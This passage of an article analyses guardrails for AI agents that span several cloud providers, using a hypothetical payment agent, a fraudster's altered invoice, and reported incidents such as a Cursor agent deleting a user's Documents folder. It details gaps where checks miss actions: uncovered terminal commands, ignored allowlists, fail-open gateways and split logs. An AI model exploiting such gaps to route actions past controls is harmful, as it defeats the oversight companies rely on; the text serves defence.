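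The names of settings are a poor guide to what they cover. In the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident*, a user reported that the agent had deleted his Documents folder. Support replied that "External-File Protection" applied to the agent's file-editing tools but not to terminal commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. In another thread, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, support confirmed that Cursor didn't apply the list of permitted commands in sandbox mode, although the settings page made it look active.

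A company can find such gaps by testing, much as Toyoda and colleagues did. It could create a worthless volume, forbid its deletion, and try to delete it by each of the five methods. The cloud provider's records would show whether the volume survived. Those records are better evidence than the guardrail's log, which can't include requests the guardrail never received.

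## What changes when an agent spans several providers

A company can easily find a cloud provider's records when the agent, the model and the volume are all in the same cloud, but often they aren't. According to TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025*, only 8% of organizations use a single cloud provider. Of those that use several, 63% have a primary one and use the others for small, separate purposes. These figures cover cloud use in general, but an agent that works with a company's existing systems will often have to operate across several providers too.

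### One payment through three companies

Suppose the Northgate agent's harness runs on AWS, where the company also keeps its invoices, and the `query` tool is behind AWS's agent gateway. The harness calls a model on Microsoft Foundry. The `pay` tool belongs to a payment firm, which has its own gateway and screens memos with Google's Model Armor. Each company receives different text:

| Step | AWS's gateway | Microsoft's model service | The payment firm's gateway |
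|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Nothing | The request | Nothing |
| Call to `query` | The SQL | The SQL, as the model's output | Nothing |
| Result of `query` | The invoice | The invoice, in the next prompt | Nothing |
| Call to `pay` | Nothing | The account, amount and memo, as the model's output | The account, amount and memo |
| Result of `pay` | Nothing | The confirmation, in the next prompt | The confirmation |

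Microsoft receives the most complete record of the session of any provider, because the harness resends the conversation with every model call. But Microsoft's prompt-attack filters check only the latest user message and text tagged as a document. After the harness shortens a long conversation, later prompts no longer contain the original text. Only the harness, which is the customer's own program and not a guardrail, has the complete session.

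If the fraudster has replaced Northgate's account number on the invoice, AWS's gateway receives the new number but not the clerk's request or the payment. The payment firm receives the payment without the invoice. The company's Cedar rule allows payments only to two listed accounts, so it would stop the fraud if the payment went through AWS's gateway. This payment takes another route, so AWS doesn't apply the rule to it.

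Madelein van der Hout, a senior analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large enterprises will need to govern agents on different clouds as one environment, not through each vendor's separate controls. "I don't think the industry has fully solved that problem yet," van der Hout said.

### Policies that don't translate

The company would have trouble writing the same policy for each provider because their categories and scores don't match. Check Point, a security company, sells detectors that AWS customers can use in AgentCore Policy. According to EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026), they include a category for weapons and a check for unknown links. Bedrock's own checks have nothing under either name, although its misconduct category may cover some of the same text. AWS's score for violence measures severity,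 while Google's levels measure confidence.

The same policy can lead to different actions depending on the provider. Redpanda's agent platform, still in preview, can apply one guardrail to models from any provider. Its template for personal data masks phone numbers and similar details before a prompt reaches a model on Bedrock, but blocks the whole prompt with other providers. If the clerk's request contains a supplier's phone number, the agent can continue with a Bedrock model but stops with an Azure one.

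### Records that don't join

After a fraud, an investigator would find the query in AWS's log, the model calls in Microsoft's and the payment in the payment firm's. MCP no longer supplies a session identifier, so without another shared identifier, the investigator has to match these records by time and amount. That works for a single payment of 48,000, but not for dozens of payments of 900 from several sessions in the same minute.

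The harness can create an identifier and send it with every request. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list a May 2026 feature that passes arbitrary headers to an agent, so an identifier from another system can reach an agent on AWS. This helps only if the other companies also log the identifier and let the customer read their logs. AWS's tools mostly join AWS records. Since April 2026, a customer can monitor agents in many AWS accounts from one central account, but that account doesn't receive the payment firm's log.

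Split records also weaken rules that depend on the session. AgentCore Policy now supports a second language, Dogwood, in addition to Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an action runs, or keep a running total within a session, which Cedar alone can't do. Such a rule could stop twelve payments of 900 in one session if they went through AWS's gateway. In the three-provider case, the payments don't go through that gateway, so the running total stays at zero.

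AWS is also testing classifiers that use earlier turns, according to AiSeek's second-hand summary, *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). The application has to supply those turns, so the harness must again collect the history first.

### Checks that each side leaves to the other

The payment firm receives a request with valid credentials and may reasonably assume that the company has approved the payee. The company may assume that the payment firm screens payments for fraud. The money can then go to the fraudster even though both products work as designed.

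Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to name the people responsible for their agents, Observer reports. It also makes sense to assign each check to a party that has the information needed to make it. The company has the supplier list, so it could register its payees with the payment firm, which would refuse payments to anyone else. This follows AWS's design for limiting data access, in which the agent is "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper", according to AWS as quoted by Help Net Security. That design also works with logins from Microsoft's Entra ID and Okta, so a user's identity can carry across providers even where a guardrail's policy can't.

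A gateway's operator also has to decide what happens when a check fails to run. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway feature that screens messages between agents by sending them to Bedrock. If Bedrock doesn't respond, the gateway returns an error, unless its operator has chosen "fail-open", which lets the messages through. A company that relies on another firm's gateway needs to know which setting that firm uses, because with fail-open an outage removes the protection while everything appears to work.

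### One provider's guardrail for every model

One remedy is to use the same classifier whichever cloud runs the model, which gives a company one set of categories and one score scale for all its prompts. agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to apply Bedrock's filters to models on Google's or Microsoft's cloud or on a company's own machines. Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work* describes the same approach, in which Redpanda's guardrails use Bedrock to do the screening.

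A developer at Classmethod put a Bedrock model and an Azure model behind a single AWS gateway and wrote one rule against violent content to cover both. AWS accepted the rule, and it worked for the Bedrock model. But the gateway couldn't evaluate it for the Azure model, so it refused harmless Azure prompts as well as violent ones. Testing with only violent prompts would have missed this fault. With separate rules, the gateway allowed harmless prompts and blocked violent ones in all three trials for each model.

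Even on one model, the classifier was not entirely consistent. On the Bedrock side, it blocked the same violent sentence in Japanese three times out of four, probably because the score was close to the threshold. Rules on an agent's output also blocked every streamed reply, because AWS could evaluate only complete replies.

Adding a shared classifier, such as AWS's Bedrock, doesn't remove the other providers' filters. Most Foundry customers can't delete Microsoft's mandatory filters, so a prompt to an Azure model has to pass both Microsoft's checks and Bedrock's. The company running the agent also has to send AWS text that would otherwise have gone only to Microsoft. The agent's payments still go through the payment firm's gateway, where Bedrock checks nothing unless the firm agrees to use it.

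### Gateways that connect several guardrails

A company can use more than one classifier with a neutral gateway. agentgateway's *Guardrails* lists connections to OpenAI's moderation service, Bedrock Guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety and Model Armor, and a company can run several of them in sequence. Bifrost, another gateway, uses Check Point to determine whether a text matches, while Bifrost itself controls when the check runs and whether to block, redact or only record.

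If the gateway blocks every call that either of two detectors flags, and the detectors' errors are independent, their miss rates multiply, as they do for a fixed rule and a classifier. For example, two hypothetical detectors with recall of 60% and 50% would together catch 80% of harmful calls. With false-block rates of 1% and 2%, they would wrongly block about 3% of legitimate calls. But assuming independence tends to overstate recall, because two content classifiers will probably both miss a changed account number. If the second detector catches only harmful calls that the first already catches, it adds only false blocks.

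The order of the checks also matters. Posta's *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that agentgateway's chain for MCP traffic stops at the first rejection, and that each check receives the traffic as earlier checks have changed it. If the first check masks an account number, the second can't evaluate it. After a rejection, the log can't show whether the remaining checks would also have rejected the message.

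### The Agent Control Specification

Microsoft has published an open standard, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), for where checks happen and what they return. It is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, whose gateway Toyoda and colleagues tested, and leaves the rules themselves to existing policy engines. ACS has eight interception points. Posta shows which of them agentgateway can cover on the network and which need software inside the agent:

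| Point | In the Northgate payment | Where the check can run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent startup | The agent's configuration | Inside the agent |
| Input | The clerk's request | Inside the agent |
| Before a model call | The whole prompt | In the gateway |
| After a model call | The model's output, including the call to `pay` | In the gateway |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name, account, amount and memo | In the gateway |
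| After a tool call | The invoice or the confirmation | In the gateway |
| Output | The sentence telling the clerk that the invoice is paid | Inside the agent |
| Agent shutdown | The state of the session at its end, for the audit log | Inside the agent |

At each point, the policy engine receives the item to check, details of any tool involved, classifier results, and a "snapshot" of the wider context. It returns a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate, and can also order a redaction. If the policy, a classifier or the processing of a verdict fails, ACS is meant to fail closed and stop the action.

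In Microsoft's example, a Python program and a Node program use the same file, which contains a rule that an email agent may not write to outsiders, and both get the same result. The company could likewise write its payee rule once and use it for agents on different clouds. The example uses version 0.3.1, which is still a beta.

ACS doesn't solve the problem of split records, because each evaluation is independent and any information about earlier calls must be in the snapshot. The harness on AWS could supply the full session, but the payment firm could supply only its own part. ACS would still return a verdict on an incomplete snapshot, and that verdict might not show that an earlier call was missing.

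Posta argues for keeping the record in a gateway because software inside the agent is in an untrusted domain. That is a sensible precaution against a manipulated agent, but a gateway records only the traffic that goes through it. The company can keep a fuller record inside the agent, a more trustworthy but incomplete record in the gateway, or both and compare them.

### Third-party detectors in AWS's gateway

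AWS now also lets customers use other companies' detectors in AgentCore Policy. Netskope (2026) and Check Point both announced upcoming integrations on 17 June, and EconoTimes reported on 1 December that Check Point's was generally available. Check Point says customers can use third-party guardrails in every region that supports AgentCore Policy, whereas AWS launched its own Bedrock checks for AgentCore Policy in only five regions.

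The customer needs a Check Point license, registers Check Point as a provider, stores its key with AWS and writes rules that call its checks. The four checks cover prompt attacks, harmful content, personal data and unknown links. Check Point also advertised behavioral monitoring in June, but AWS doesn't list a separate check for it.

This lets a company use the same vendor's detector at AWS's gateway and at another, such as Bifrost, which may reduce differences between the two gateways' policies. It also makes the company dependent on Check Point, because AWS blocks the call if Check Point is unavailable, rejects the key or returns an error. Blocking is the safe choice for `pay`, but Check Point also has rate limits. If exceeding a limit counts as an error, a burst of month-end payments could stop legitimate work. The selected text goes to Check Point under the customer's own agreement, so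 the customer has to check what happens to any account numbers in it.

### Calibrating two detectors on the same calls

Software that gives every detector the same interface can hide how different they are. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library returns a score for each guardrail it supports. *Bedrock Guardrails*, also from Mozilla.ai, explains that the library calls ApplyGuardrail, which returns a verdict instead of a risk score, so the library reports 1.0 if Bedrock intervened and 0.0 if not. The library also leaves the common field for categories empty and puts the details elsewhere. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 would therefore give the same results with Bedrock but different results with a detector that returns a continuous score.

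Genuine scores aren't interchangeable either, even within a single product. Classmethod lists AWS's default thresholds as 0.2 for harmful content and personal data and 0.4 for prompt attacks. In AWS's policy language, the field for violent content is called `confidenceScore`, although the number measures severity.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how often the providers' guardrails disagree about the same tool calls. For chat text, overall detection rates give a minimum. In the test by Albrethsen and colleagues, Model Armor's recall on multi-turn jailbreaks was 43 percentage points higher than that of Prompt Shields, so the two must have disagreed on at least 43% of them.

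A company can measure this itself by running both detectors on one labeled set of its own calls. It then sets a separate threshold for each detector so that both have the same false-block rate, and compares their recall. In this hypothetical example, the set contains 3,000 legitimate calls and 200 harmful ones:

| Detector | Threshold | Legitimate calls blocked | Harmful calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
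| A | 0.6 | 3 (0.1%) | 80 (40%) |
| B | 0.6 | 90 (3%) | 140 (70%) |
| A | 0.4 | 15 (0.5%) | 124 (62%) |
| B | 0.8 | 15 (0.5%) | 96 (48%) |

A catches more harmful calls than B when both have the same false-block rate. B seems far better at a shared threshold of 0.6 only because it blocks far more of all calls. The company can use the same data to decide whether to run both. If A and B both catch 70 of the harmful calls at their new thresholds, together they catch 150 (124 + 96 − 70), or 75%. If they share 5 of their wrong blocks, together they block 25 legitimate calls, or about 0.8%. The company can then weigh catching 26 more harmful calls than A alone against making 10 more wrong blocks, taking into account that harmful calls are much rarer in real traffic.

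Both detectors have to evaluate every call, including those the other would block, so the test can't use a chain that stops at the first rejection. AWS and agentgateway each have a suitable mode. agentgateway can record what Bedrock detects in model traffic and forward the content unchanged. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that evaluates a rule on real requests without enforcing it and counts how many decisions the rule would have changed. AWS suggests starting with a threshold such as 0.7, but it describes the logged score as belonging to a rule that matched, so scores below the threshold may not be logged. If the company also wants the scores of calls that fall below 0.7, a much lower trial threshold is safer.

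The company has to repeat the test whenever a vendor updates its detector or the agent gets a new tool.

### Staying with one provider

A company can avoid many of these problems by keeping its agents with one provider. If `pay` goes through AWS's gateway, the Cedar rule applies, a Dogwood rule can track the total, and AWS records the query and the payment in the same system. The company can still use models from OpenAI and Google, because AWS's managed harness, which entered preview in April 2026, supports them. AWS also announced a service at its re:Invent conference that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

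Van der Hout agrees that AgentCore can give an agent an identity, restrict its access and record what it does. But if one company supplies the infrastructure, the agent's runtime and the security controls, customers still need independent ways to test whether the controls work. AWS earns money from both the agents and the guardrails, and a customer who has only AWS's log can't discover an action that AWS failed to log. If every checkpoint relies on the same detector, wording that gets past one will also probably get past the others.

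For a company with one payment agent, the single provider still seems the better choice, because a missing rule on `pay` is more dangerous than a slightly weaker classifier. The bank is still a separate company, so its statement gives the customer a record of payments that AWS doesn't control. Comparing the statement with the gateway's log every day would reveal any payment that bypassed the gateway.
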